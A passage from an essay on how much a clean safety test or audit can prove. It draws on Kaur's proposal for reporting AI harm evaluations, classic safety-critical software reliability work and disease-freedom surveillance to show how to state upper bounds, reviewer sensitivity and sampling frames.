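Kaur proposes that developers complete a form for each type of harm before citing a clean test as evidence of safety. They would report the exact number of tests and failures, the unit, the correlation within clusters, the upper bound and the likelihood ratio. They would also report how often the procedure finds the harm in a model known to be capable of it. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the model is safe or the test is weak. If the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to detect, the developer would have to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. In a preliminary review of nine published documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and tests.

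The paper describes its mathematics as elementary, and it relies on assumed harm rates because developers have published few measured ones. It also has no data on real attacks. Kaur compared benchmark prompts with 9,089 ordinary user queries and found them very different, but that comparison doesn't show whether benchmark prompts resemble what attackers send. A clean benchmark result is not evidence about harm in use unless the benchmark prompts are related to the prompts the system receives in use. An auditor who samples at random from a list of real decisions avoids this problem for every decision on the list.

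According to Kaur, an adaptive method would overturn the claim about rare harms if the number of tests it required grew more slowly than 1/p as the harm rate p fell. The importance sampling of Angell and colleagues needs fewer samples than plain testing, so an audit of a given size could detect rarer harms. But the savings at the rates they tested do not establish how the required number of samples grows as harm becomes much rarer.

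### Lessons from aircraft and nuclear software

Engineers reached similar conclusions about safety-critical software decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once every ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

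One proposed shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If the versions fail independently, two will almost never fail together, and testers can calculate a tiny failure rate for the whole system from modest tests of each version. Butler and Finelli objected that testers can't verify independence at the required level. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and testers who assumed independence would think the system hundreds of times safer than it is. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than independence predicted. An auditor who multiplies two reviewers' miss rates to estimate how often both miss an abuse also assumes independence, and an audit that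 finds nothing can't verify that assumption either.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the argument in Bayesian terms. Someone who starts with a particular kind of ignorance about a program's failure rate, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, should give it an even chance of surviving another 1,000. They could give it an even chance of surviving a million hours only if they had thought that almost as likely before the test. In one of the paper's examples, the prior probability had to be 46 percent.

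Engineers usually start with some knowledge of a system. They may know that the design is simple, that its developers have a good record, or that a mathematical proof rules out certain faults. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps but thought it usually too weak for the most demanding requirements. For example, if a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, their formula gives the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of success. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description that may not match the real world.

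Later work strengthens the reply. In their 2011 review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that good development practice is evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor gives perfection some prior probability, each run without failure can raise that probability, and with it the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is low. The assessor still has to rule out less reassuring explanations for the lack of failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independent tests can make such assessments extremely optimistic.

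The 90 percent prior probability of no campaign in the running example plays the same role as a probability of perfection. If the auditor instead considered every rate of abuse from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, then after 5,000 clean reviews the probability that none of the 995,000 unread decisions was an abuse would be only 0.5 percent. That prior is far too pessimistic about most authorities, but the result shows how much of the confidence after a clean audit comes from the prior.

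An authority can justify a favourable prior with evidence from outside the sample, such as controls that stop any one official from both making and concealing a decision. It shouldn't use earlier clean audits to justify a strong prior and then count them again as new evidence. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, takes a cautious alternative approach by calculating the result for a collection of priors and reporting the worst.

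### Writing the statement

Other fields have already changed their wording. Because nobody can prove the complete absence of scrapie, the EU replaced "free" of the disease with "negligible risk", as *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic* explains. An auditor reporting a clean result should include:

- **The number of abuses the design could detect.** Give the detection probability for a stated number, such as ten. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* claims at least 95 percent confidence that one island's koalas are free of a bacterium, on the condition that an infection would affect at least 2 percent of them and has at most a 7 percent chance of arriving each year.
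- **The sampling frame.** Name the list, who compiled it and what it leaves out. When researchers tested livestock in Georgia and Armenia for a viral disease, they excluded the areas they had not sampled and limited their conclusions to the rest, according to *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*.
- **Reviewer sensitivity and how the auditor measured it.** One way is to plant realistic invented abuses among the files without telling the reviewers. If they recognise 10 out of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for their sensitivity runs from 27 to 73 percent. The report should also give the reviewers' instructions, because a red-team exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions left out, as *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) argues.
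- **The strata.** Give the size of each stratum and the number of reviews in it, and explain why the auditor expected abuse there. If publishing the details would help an abuser, an independent body can check them in private.
- **The upper bound.** State it as a number of abuses as well as a rate, separately for each stratum, and adjust it for sensitivity and clustering.

Suppose an authority announces that it is "99% compliant, no abuse found". Like the compliance rate for the FBI's searches, the percentage means little without the list it covers and the errors reviewers could recognise. If the announcement rests on a plain random sample and the reviewers recognised 10 of the 20 planted abuses, an accurate version would be:

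The auditor reviewed a simple random sample of 5,000 of the 1,000,000 decisions on the authority's list for last year. About 1 percent contained ordinary errors (95 percent confidence interval: 0.7 to 1.3 percent). Reviewers found no targeted abuse, but they recognised only 10 of 20 invented abuses in a blind test. If they recognise half of real abuses, the audit had a 2.5 percent chance of finding at least one if the list contained ten. Under the same assumption, the auditor can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the list contains fewer than about 1,200 abuses. If reviewers recognise 27 percent, the lowest rate consistent with the test, that limit rises to about 2,200. The audit did not cover decisions missing from the list.
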